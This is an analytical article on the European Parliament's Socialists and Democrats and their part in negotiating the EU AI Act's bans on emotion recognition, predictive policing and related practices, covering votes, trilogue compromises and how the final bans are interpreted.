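# The Socialists and Democrats and the EU AI Act's bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric categorisation

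## How the Socialists and Democrats came to back the bans, and how the bans were negotiated

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. High-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, are lawful, but their makers and users must meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 5 prohibits certain practices altogether. Four of those prohibitions came from the European Parliament; the European Commission, which drafted the law, had not proposed them. They concern:

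- emotion recognition, which means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face or voice;
- predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast who will offend, or where and when offences will occur;
- biometric categorisation, which assigns people to groups, such as race or religion, on the basis of biometric data;
- untargeted scraping, the bulk collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV without aiming at particular people.

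The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) were among the main backers of all four bans. They are the centre-left group in the European Parliament, where members sit by political family, not by country. According to the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the group had 140 members when Parliament gave the law its final approval in March 2024. Only the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), with 178, was larger.

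### The negotiators and the Commission's proposal

An EU law of this kind begins with a proposal from the Commission. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, each settle a position on it. Inside Parliament, a rapporteur leads the work on the bill, and shadow rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups or for a second committee. The committees vote on a draft, and the full Parliament then votes on a mandate for negotiation. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in private, in sessions called trilogues, until they agree on a single text. Parliament and the Council must both adopt that text before it becomes law.

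In October 2021 Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Group, was drafting Parliament's report for the internal market committee (Rogal, 2021, *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*). Later the civil liberties committee took joint charge of the bill, and Benifei shared the lead with Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian, was the Group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee. The Group therefore had strong influence over the text but did not control it, because Benifei needed Tudorache to agree to whatever he proposed.

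The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 already prohibited subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm, the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. It also prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This technology, which includes live facial recognition, identifies people at a distance by matching them to a database. The ban on its use had wide exceptions. According to *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, police could use it to search for the victims of any crime, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to pursue suspects for any of 32 listed offences. The proposal classed as high-risk, but did not ban, systems that detect emotions for the police or estimate a person's risk of offending.

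### The resolution of October 2021

The Group had adopted most of its later positions before Parliament began to amend the bill. It did so during work on a non-binding resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice, which Vitanov wrote as rapporteur. The civil liberties committee approved his report in June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*, the committee's members wanted to ban behavioural policing, private facial recognition databases and the scoring of citizens, and opposed lie detectors at the EU's external borders.

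Some EPP members then tried in plenary to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence* reports that Parliament rejected their amendments on 5 October. Parliament adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to its *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Rogal found that the Socialists and Democrats, Renew and the Greens voted in favour without exception, while all but seven EPP members voted against.

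Two of the four later bans closely resemble what Parliament asked for. It wanted an end to predictive policing based on behavioural data and a ban on private databases like that of Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from pictures it had collected on the web. It also wanted to stop iBorderCtrl, a project to test automated lie detection on travellers entering the EU. Automated lie detection is closely related to emotion recognition.

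Vitanov told the plenary about people who had lost social benefits because of faulty software or had been arrested after a wrong facial match. He said the victims were always the poor, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. Ylva Johansson, the Commissioner for home affairs, answered that technology had helped the Dutch police quickly catch the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries, and that nobody had to choose between fundamental rights and protecting lives. Her position was closer to the EPP's than to Vitanov's, an early sign of where resistance to new bans would come from.

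In its statement on the vote, *S&Ds on artificial intelligence*, the S&D Group credited an "S&D-led progressive majority". The word "led" is fair, since Vitanov had written the report. But the liberals were just as firm. Karen Melchior, a Danish member of Renew, said predictive profiling was as dangerous to democracy as nuclear bombs are to living creatures.

### From the draft report to the committee vote

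Benifei and Tudorache's joint draft report on the AI Act, presented in April 2022, added predictive policing to the prohibited practices. Parliament's other additions to Article 5 came from the amendments that members tabled that June and the compromises that the groups based on them. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, later put the total number of amendments at about 3,300.

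Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022), a page on a site that follows the work of individual members, lists 441 amendments under the name of Birgit Sippel, a German Socialist on the civil liberties committee. The list mixes two overlapping sets, and it is hard to say exactly which amendments were the Group's. Amendment 314 rewrites the first recital (the recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) to make protecting fundamental rights, health, safety and the environment the purpose of the Act, with the internal market second. Amendment 316 keeps the internal market first in the same recital and adds the environment and the Union's values to the interests that the law protects. The list also includes two versions of a new recital 2a, one protecting national labour law and the right to strike and the other preserving existing prohibitions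 in other EU laws.

Sippel had evidently signed more than one package of amendments. An amendment on her list is good evidence that a Socialist backed the idea, but whether the Group did depends on who else signed it. Both sets of amendments would have given the law wider protective aims than the Commission had.

The two committees voted on the compromise text on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, reports 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions, but its official roll call, *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), lists 83 names in favour. The text included all four bans, along with a full ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places and a near-complete ban on remote biometric identification in recorded footage.

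All 23 of the Group's members who took part voted for the text. So did 26 of the 29 from the EPP, including Jeroen Lenaers, who spoke for the EPP's amendments in plenary a month later. No member of The Left voted for it; four voted against and two abstained. The Left complained that the committees had not gone far enough. Kateřina Konečná, who spoke for The Left in the plenary debate, objected that employers could still track workers with AI without their consent.

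### The dispute with the EPP

The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) is the verbatim record of the plenary debate on 13 June 2023. Benifei counted the four bans among the main improvements to the Commission's text. Tudorache said that Parliament did not want predictive policing in the European Union, "full stop". Kim van Sparrentak, for the Greens, asked for bans on emotion recognition and on systems that claim to recognise gender or sexuality. Svenja Hahn, for Renew, rejected facial recognition as a means of surveillance in public places. These groups were the Socialists' allies, and they had few remaining disagreements over the four bans.

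In his speech, Vitanov said some EPP members had tabled amendments on "biometric identity" that would water down the committee agreement enough to "make all those bans meaningless". He expected the EPP to argue that such systems catch criminals, and responded by describing a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers tried to get past an AI system trained to detect humans. All eight succeeded, some by somersaulting for 300 metres and others by hiding under cardboard boxes. He concluded that those who want to hide from AI will find a way, and the innocent will suffer. He added that a flawed technology stays flawed whoever uses it, so the danger was not confined to autocracies.

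Lenaers replied in defence of the amendments. He said every second counts when a child goes missing, because 76 per cent of the abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. The EPP wanted to let the police use the technology in narrowly defined situations, to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and pursue serious criminals. He called the Commission's original exceptions balanced and presented the amendments as a return to them.

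The two men were talking about remote biometric identification. The EPP's amendments would have restored exceptions for live facial recognition but left the bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, biometric categorisation and untargeted scraping unchanged, so Vitanov's phrase "all those bans" was too broad if he meant the whole list. His story is also weaker than he made it sound. It shows that a determined person can evade a detector, which matters in the hunt for terrorists, but an abducted child is not trying to evade anyone. The evidence of racial bias was his better argument, and Lenaers did not address it.

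The next day, Parliament rejected all of the EPP's amendments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, and then adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei said afterwards that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the report and that he expected the party to be constructive from then on. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the four bans in nearly the same words the committees had used, including one on emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education.

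The Group issued a press release that day, *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. It listed the ban on predictive policing and a ban on emotion recognition in "sensitive areas such as border management, law enforcement and education" among the priorities it had managed "to anchor in the text". It also claimed a ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces. It did not mention biometric categorisation or scraping.

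### The trilogues

The first trilogue opened that same evening. The sessions of July and early October dealt mainly with less disputed parts of the law, and the negotiators left the prohibitions until late in the process. In its note of 17 October 2023, the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, set out a possible bargain. Parliament would give up some of its added prohibitions or accept narrower ones, the practices dropped from the list would be classed as high-risk, and the governments might accept some monitoring at EU level in return. The governments already seemed open to the scraping ban, but they called biometric categorisation and predictive policing important tools for law enforcement.

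At a privacy conference on 15 November, Benifei said that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, though he also spoke of urgency and of wanting an agreement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.

The trilogue meant to be the last began on Wednesday 6 December. After 22 hours the negotiators reached a provisional deal on foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, which many observers had expected to be the main obstacle. The prohibitions proved harder. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them on Friday, and that the Council was ready to make some concessions, but as few as possible where security was at stake. That day 70 civil society groups published Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act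 negotiators* (2023), which urged lawmakers to reject any attempt to legalise "dangerous and discriminatory police AI".

During the session the Council proposed a written package headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The governments accepted the scraping ban, but they would prohibit emotion recognition only at work and in education. Police would be allowed to categorise people by traits such as race or religion if the trait was directly linked to a specific crime. The ban on predictive policing would cover only criminal investigations based solely on a prediction. Police would also be allowed to use live facial recognition for a list of serious offences.

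The package divided both Parliament's side and the Socialists. Henning, drawing on reports by the news outlet Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache seemed to have supported the Council's demands at least for a time, and that Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish president of the Group, had too. Benifei opposed them. García Pérez's party governed Spain, and Henning thought it had an obvious interest in presenting a successful compromise before Spain's Council presidency ended.

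That account deserves some caution because it is second-hand, Henning hedged it, and the motive is inferred from her party's position. It is still plausible, because the Spanish presidency had been working towards such a bargain since October. If it is right, the pressure on Benifei to settle came partly from the head of his own Group. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed among themselves on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions, and the two sides closed the deal late on 8 December. The final text on emotion recognition follows the Council's package almost word for word. On biometric categorisation, the governments did not get their exception for traits linked to a crime, at least not in that form.

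### The final vote and the claim of no concessions

The two committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The plenary approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Group was almost unanimous. The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, from the committee roll call and HowTheyVote.eu's count.

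| Group | Committees, May 2023 | Plenary, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 23 – 0 – 0 | 129 – 0 – 1 |
| EPP | 26 – 2 – 1 | 153 – 1 – 4 |
| Renew | 14 – 0 – 3 | 80 – 2 – 7 |
| Greens | 11 – 0 – 0 | 58 – 6 – 0 |
| The Left | 0 – 4 – 2 | 4 – 21 – 4 |

On the day of the vote, the S&D Group issued *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*. In it, Benifei said the Socialists and Democrats had defended fundamental rights in every round of negotiations "without making any concessions", and he credited the Group with the bans on crime prediction, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition "in the workplace or in education". Vitanov spoke of immense pressure from industry, lobbyists and certain member states, but neither man mentioned pressure from within the Group.

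The claim is inconsistent with the Group's own release from nine months earlier. In June 2023 the Group said it had secured a ban on emotion recognition in areas including border management and law enforcement. By March 2024 it no longer listed either area, because Parliament had conceded both. The ban on real-time facial recognition, which the Group had also claimed in June, by then had exceptions for missing persons, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes, much as the EPP had wanted. It would have been accurate to say that the Group had pressed for the bans throughout and that most of them survived in some form.

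### The law since 2024

The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, earlier than most of the Act. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, the top of the range that Parliament announced in *Artificial Intelligence Act* after the December deal. The Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025. These give its own interpretation and are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the bans mean.

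Later that year, the Group saw a leaked draft of the Commission's proposal to amend the Act and protested before the proposal was published. In a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technological sovereignty, the Group rejected any reopening of the Act and called it "irresponsible to lower the level of protection" (Stieffatre, *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms*). It made the letter public on 11 November 2025. Eight days later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make compliance easier (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written for Parliament's research service).

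The Group then took part in the reopening it had rejected. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian, followed the file for the Group in the civil liberties committee. In the final debate he argued for a European model of AI that combines competitiveness and technological progress with fundamental rights, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. When Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, 114 of the Group's members voted for it, 4 voted against and 11 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

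The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones some of the Act's obligations but leaves the wording of the four bans unchanged. It changes Article 5 only by adding a prohibition on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, another on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and two paragraphs that define the scope of both. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary of the changes that the law firm Abreu Advogados published that July.

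## Emotion recognition: banned at work and in education, allowed for police and borders

Emotion recognition software takes in a recording of a person, such as video or audio, and returns the name of a feeling. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, a submission by an American privacy organisation to the Dutch data protection authority, explains that the software first extracts features from the recording. For a face, these might be the position of the eyebrows, the width of the eyes and whether the mouth is open. The software then compares the features with a large set of examples labelled with emotions and outputs the label that fits best.

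An emotion recognition system can be no more accurate than the link between its labels and what people feel. If angry people usually do not scowl, or if people often scowl for other reasons, a system that labels scowls as anger will often be wrong, even if it detects every scowl correctly.

### The scientific objection

Psychologists have good evidence that the link between facial expressions and emotions is weak. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs, Marsella and colleagues, reviewed more than 1,000 studies of how people show and recognise emotions such as anger, fear and happiness. Angry people scowled more often than chance would predict, but only about 30 per cent of the time, so a system that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it. It would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they are concentrating. The reviewers named three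 shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability across cultures and situations.

Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that Recital 44 of the AI Act lists the same three shortcomings. This suggests that the recital's drafters knew the review. The recital adds that expressions vary even within a single individual, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

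The review dealt mainly with faces. Systems that combine the face with the voice or the pulse may do better, but their developers still need to know what the people in the test recordings felt, and usually they have only those people's own reports or observers' guesses. The objection that the readings are unreliable applies at a border as much as in an office.

### Who proposed the ban

The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban before Parliament did. In a joint opinion in 2021, they described using AI to infer emotions as "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it everywhere, except for well-specified uses in health or research. The American think tank Future of Privacy Forum quotes the opinion in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, its analysis of the final ban.

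Benifei and Tudorache did not include the idea in their April 2022 draft report. Civil society organisations complained about the gap in a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decision-making.

Amendment 1036 of June 2022, which Parltrack lists under Birgit Sippel's name, rewrote the definition of an emotion recognition system, and Parliament later adopted almost the same words. Amendment 1225, from the same month, would have banned polygraphs and similar tools. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) names the amendment's seven signatories, all Socialists, including Sippel and Petar Vitanov. The proposed ban fitted Vitanov's earlier campaign against lie detectors at the border, but it did not cover emotion recognition at work or at school.

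Other groups were at least as active. The same voting list shows that the Greens, several members of Renew and The Left each proposed new prohibitions for Article 5. The list names the proposers but omits the text of their amendments, so it doesn't show who first proposed the ban at work and in education. All these proposals would lapse once the committees adopted a single compromise amendment in their place.

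One Green proposal anticipated the reasoning behind the final ban. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes an amendment against intrusive monitoring, such as the use of software to watch students during exams, wherever an institution has power over the people it monitors. Parliament did not go that far, and Marcel Kolaja, who wrote the culture and education committee's opinion on the bill, told the plenary that exam monitoring would be high-risk.

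In the same debate on 13 June 2023, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Socialist, asked members whether they wanted emotion recognition in their children's schools or at work, and answered that Parliament did not. The European Parliament's verbatim record shows that members of other groups also supported the ban. Lagodinsky mocked software supposed to detect whether Manfred Weber, the EPP leader, was happy or cross. Karen Melchior of Renew attacked "pseudo-scientific behavioural recognition". The Socialists were one of at least three groups that backed the ban, and the surviving documents do not show that they started it.

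### What Parliament adopted

Amendment 226 in Parliament's position prohibited anyone from selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer a person's emotions in law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education. It had no exceptions, although Parliament's ban on biometric categorisation allowed approved therapeutic uses. A hospital therefore could not have used the technology even to protect the health of its own staff.

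Parliament also widened the definition. The Commission had proposed to cover systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Amendment 191 added thoughts and states of mind, and extended the definition to groups as well as individuals. It also added "biometric-based data" as a second source of information, which amendment 187 defined as data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural signals.

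The extra term closed a loophole. EU data protection law counts a measurement as biometric data only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person, and Parliament wanted the AI Act to use that definition. A pulse reading or a change in skin moisture may help in guessing whether someone is stressed without revealing who they are. The digital rights organisation Access Now warned in *Prohibiting Biometric Categorisation* (2023) that providers could use this gap to argue that the Act did not apply to them, and proposed a nearly identical definition. Its example was software that infers gender from the odour of sweat.

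Parliament's text would have classified emotion recognition outside the four areas as high-risk, according to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, a summary on the European criminal law site eucrim. Parliament and the Council therefore both wanted to regulate the technology everywhere, but they disagreed about how much of it to ban.

### What the governments changed

Before the last trilogue, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* reported on leaked Council papers that suggested limiting the ban to work and education. Amnesty called this "a bizarre limitation" because it considered emotion recognition a violation of human dignity in any setting. The Council's December package added an exception for medical or safety reasons, which the final Article 5(1)(f) kept.

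| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Final Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Police, borders, work, education | Work, education | Work, education |
| Conduct | Sale, putting into service, use | Use | Sale, putting into service, use |
| Exceptions | None | Medical or safety reasons | Medical or safety reasons |
| Police and border use | Banned | High-risk | High-risk |

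Parliament did win one point. The Council would have banned only the use of such systems, but the final article also covers their sale, so regulators can pursue a supplier without finding each employer that bought the product.

The governments' recorded reasons for giving the police more leeway concern police AI in general and do not explain how reading emotions would help an officer. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, an article published on eucrim during the trilogues, reports that police worried about a single law for every sector. Some governments responded by arguing for a separate law on police use of AI. The Council also stayed close to the Commission's original balance between law enforcement and human rights.

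The final law's ban rests on two arguments, the weakness of the science and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and pupils. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies the second as the main reason for choosing these two areas. Neither argument justifies treating the border differently from the office, because the science is also weak at the border and a traveller facing a guard has even less power than an employee facing a manager.

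High-risk status requires testing, documentation and human oversight, which a defender of the compromise could say addresses the danger without a ban. These duties are substantial, but they suit emotion recognition badly. A manufacturer can't test whether a traveller was really afraid, or whether the fear had anything to do with a crime, as reliably as it can test whether a face-matching system picked the right person.

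The final law also dropped Parliament's wider definition of emotion recognition. It returns to the Commission's wording, which covers emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, and leaves out thoughts, states of mind, groups and biometric-based data. Lawmakers partly made up for this by defining biometric data without requiring that it allow unique identification. However, under Recital 14, that definition should be interpreted in light of data protection law, which does include this requirement.

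The Commission applies the broader definition in its guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this disregards the recital, and warns that the narrower definition would exclude many systems from the ban. The Commission has the better case, because the same recital in the adopted text lists emotion recognition as a use of biometric data separate from identification.

### Four uses under the final law

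It is illegal for a call centre to analyse its employees' voices to see who sounds cheerful and who sounds irritated. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual workspaces and recruitment, and the Dutch data protection authority also includes work from home. Calling the system a wellness tool does not make it lawful, since the Commission does not accept the monitoring of stress or burnout as a medical or safety reason. Software that only registers a raised voice, without inferring emotion from it, is lawful.

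The ban does not protect customers, so a company may analyse their emotions during phone calls, subject to the rules for high-risk systems and data protection law. But the Commission expects the company to ensure that it does not track employees in the process, which is difficult when one recording contains both voices.

In 2022, before the ban existed, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached several principles of EU data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in voice recordings. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority stressed that employees are in a subordinate position, and the AI Act later made a similar point. Under data protection law, an authority must weigh the interests in each case, but Article 5 of the AI Act makes that unnecessary where an employer reads its workers'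 emotions.

The call centre could also transcribe its calls and look for anger in the words alone. The Commission's guidelines place inference from written text outside the ban because text is not biometric data. An employer may therefore search staff emails for signs of resentment without breaching Article 5, though data protection law still applies. The exclusion does not cover typing rhythm, because recital 15 of the Act lists keystroke characteristics among the features that biometric systems use.

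The Court of Justice could overturn this exclusion and decide that the ban covers text as well. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the restriction to biometric data from the definition of an emotion recognition system, a term that the article does not use.

A camera that detects fatigue in a lorry driver is lawful because recital 18 treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. The employer does not need the safety exception unless the camera also detects anger. The Commission interprets that exception narrowly. The system must protect life or health, the need must be explicit, and the employer may not reuse the data for other purposes. Preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. In practice the boundary between physical states and emotions is blurred, since a tired face and a sad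 one can look alike.

The Commission regards it as illegal for a school to use emotion recognition to infer how interested or attentive its pupils are. Software that only tracks a student's eyes during an online exam, to check for forbidden notes, is outside the ban as long as it doesn't infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unsettled whether the ban covers a product built for another purpose that infers emotions as a secondary function.

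The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Software that predicts from an employee's face that she is about to resign might therefore be lawful. The Dutch authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the matter, although one of their examples is a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent.

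Parliament lost most on lie detectors for travellers. In the EU-funded iBorderCtrl trial, an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software examined their faces for signs of deception. Article 5 does not prohibit border authorities from using such a system. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes polygraphs and similar tools used by police and migration authorities. In December 2023, the Council had wanted to delete those entries because, according to a note in the text that Henning published, the general entry on biometrics already covered them.

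Parliament's own ban might not have covered lie detectors. Amendment 226 mentioned only emotions, so a supplier could have argued that its product detected lies, not emotions. The Socialists' amendment 1225 would have ruled out that argument by naming polygraphs.

### The Group's claim

The Group's March 2024 claim describes the law on work and education accurately, but it omits the medical and safety exception.

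Crediting the Socialists is harder to justify. They signed the proposals for a wider definition and a ban on lie detectors, but both failed. The ban at work and in education came out of a compromise among several groups, and Benifei, as rapporteur, can fairly claim a share of the credit for that. But the terms he secured on emotion recognition in the trilogue were those the Council had offered, apart from the extension to suppliers.

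## Predictive policing: from a general ban to a ban on predictions based solely on profiling

Predictive policing software looks for patterns in records of past crime and uses them to score people or areas. A person-based system scores an individual, for instance on the probability that a prisoner will commit a violent offence after release. A place-based system scores areas to help police decide where to send patrols. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list European examples of both, including the place-based systems CAS in the Netherlands and Precobs in Germany and Switzerland, and OxRec, a Dutch probation tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending.

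### How biased records affect predictions

Crime records list the offences police know about, which depend partly on where they patrol. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, but the police patrol one twice as heavily. They might detect 20 offences there and 10 in the other. Software trained on those records will rate the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky and recommend keeping the patrols there. The next month's records will seem to confirm the forecast, even though the districts have the same number of offences. If the police respond by sending more patrols, the gap will grow. The effect is probably weaker for burglary, which victims often report themselves, than for offences that come to light only when an officer is present.

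The same thing can happen to a person. If the police frequently stop someone, that person's record grows, which raises their score and gives the police a reason to stop them again. The European Commission describes a tool that scores children and adolescents on their risk of "future violent and property offending". A child's score can rise because a sibling, friend or parent has a high one. The police then register the child, carry out extra inspections and make referrals to youth care services. Each inspection may uncover something that would have gone unnoticed in a family that was not inspected.

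The Commission accepts that historical crime data may reinforce bias and that a system may overlook circumstances missing from its data. Such bias affects crime maps as well as risk scores for individuals, which is a reason to regulate both, but the final law bans only some of the individual scores.

### What Parliament wanted to ban

The ban in Benifei and Tudorache's draft report of April 2022 covered risk assessments of individuals. Two amendments that June, 1222 and 1307, added places and groups. Amendment 1222, which Parltrack lists under Birgit Sippel's name, covered "individual or place-based risk assessments" and predictions based on the past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups.

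The European Parliament (2023) adopted a position that combined most of these ideas in amendment 224. The amendment prohibited the sale and use of AI to assess the risk that a person would offend or reoffend, or to predict an offence. The ban applied if the system relied on profiling, on personality traits and characteristics, or on past criminal behaviour. It covered both individuals and groups, and both criminal and administrative offences, without exceptions.

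Parliament publicised the ban as covering predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour, which suggests that crime maps would have been illegal. Tudorache's blanket rejection of predictive policing in the plenary debate suggests the same. The wording of amendment 224 is less clear. It mentions location only as "the person's location", one characteristic of an individual among others, so it may not cover a map of likely burglaries, which is not about any individual.

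The amendment could, however, be read as banning crime maps, because it also covered "predicting the occurrence" of an offence from the past criminal behaviour of groups, and a burglary map is built from past burglaries. The ban covers maps if that phrase describes a separate purpose, but not if it describes one reason for "making risk assessments of natural persons or groups", because maps are used to assess streets. A court would more likely have chosen the second reading, since amendment 1222 had proposed the words "place-based" and Parliament left them out.

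### The governments' case and their counter-offers

The Council's position of December 2022 contained no ban on predictive policing. By 24 November 2023, its presidency was willing to accept a ban on individual predictions, but only "in a limited and targeted way", according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency attributed this limit to the member states' lack of flexibility. In a passage about other exceptions for law enforcement, it wrote that the authorities must be able to go on using AI in their "vital work".

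That argument is thin, but the governments could have pointed to a real weakness in Parliament's text. It would have banned AI tools that estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend, such as OxRec, because they rely on past criminal behaviour. The European Commission notes that EU law requires an assessment of the danger of reoffending for people convicted of sexually abusing children, and amendment 224 would have barred the use of AI in that assessment. A probation officer can make the assessment without software, and a duty to assess risk does not show that software does it well. But a parole decision about someone with a conviction is different from a police visit to someone who has done nothing, and Parliament treated the two alike.

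The Commission also argues that prediction can help police forces with few resources work more efficiently and prevent crimes. This argument applies most directly to maps and patrols. It depends on the predictions being accurate, and the feedback described above can make poor predictions look accurate.

The presidency's November draft would have banned predicting a person's criminal behaviour "based solely on the output of that system", and only where this infringed fundamental or civil rights. According to a comment in the draft, predictive policing would remain high-risk in most cases. The wording was nearly circular, since a system's prediction is its output, and the condition about rights would have left police and regulators arguing over each case.

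The text of the Council's December package that Henning published left predictions lawful and restricted only criminal investigations based solely on them. Even those investigations would have been banned only if there was no reasonable suspicion and no meaningful human assessment of the prediction. A police force could have avoided the ban by having an officer review the prediction. It could also have put a person on a watch list or sent officers to their home, as long as it did not open an investigation.

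| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council, December 2023 | Final Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Assessing the risk of offending; predicting offences | Placing a person under criminal investigation | Assessing or predicting a person's risk of offending |
| Basis | Profiling, traits (including location) or past criminal behaviour | Solely an AI prediction, without suspicion or human assessment | Solely profiling or traits |
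| Offences | Criminal and administrative | Criminal | Criminal |
| Sale covered | Yes | No | Yes |

The final text is more of a compromise than the one on emotion recognition. Parliament kept the ban on sale and a ban on the prediction itself, so the law applies even if no investigation has begun. The governments contributed the word "solely" and an exception for tools that support human assessment. The ban no longer refers to groups, location or past criminal behaviour.

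### What "solely" means

EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their behaviour. On a literal reading, almost any computer-generated score about an individual is profiling, even one that draws on a list of convictions, so the word "solely" would exclude very little from the ban.

The European Commission gives the word "solely" more effect. In its view, a system escapes the ban if it also takes other elements into account, provided that these are "real, substantial and meaningful". A supplier therefore cannot avoid the ban by adding one trivial variable to a profile-based product. The most important factor is whether objective and verifiable facts about the person already exist. Recital 42 of the Act lists characteristics that are not enough on their own, including nationality, place of birth, number of children,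 level of debt and type of car.

Article 5(1)(d) also expressly exempts systems that support the human assessment of a person's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the activity. The word "already" means that the assessment must rest on such facts before the system is used to support it. An officer who simply agrees with a score adds no facts, so human approval alone does not make a profile-based prediction lawful.

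The Commission draws here on a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice about software that checks air passengers' data for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The Court required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria to decide whether the passenger might really be involved. Staff also had to guard against discrimination in these reviews.

### A profile, a suspect and a map

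The European Commission assumes that it is illegal for the police to score residents for their risk of committing terrorism using only their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. This holds whether the software scores one person or thousands at once. It also holds if the police first build a general profile of past terrorists, because applying that profile to an individual is itself profiling.

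Suppose the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying guns. Software combines information about high-crime locations with number-plate records of the suspects' cars and helps investigators assess the risk. The Commission regards this as lawful because the suspicion rests on facts the police had before they used the software. The system is still high-risk, so the people who oversee it must have the competence and authority to question its output, and must watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

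The ban does not cover a map that scores districts for burglary risk, because the map assesses no particular person. The Commission puts acoustic sensors that locate gunshots in the same category. But if a system uses the map to rate a man as a likely offender partly because he lives in a high-crime district, it assesses a person, and the ban applies if the rest of the score is also based only on profiling. Police can still lawfully send more patrols to his street, even though he is then more likely to be stopped than an identical man elsewhere.

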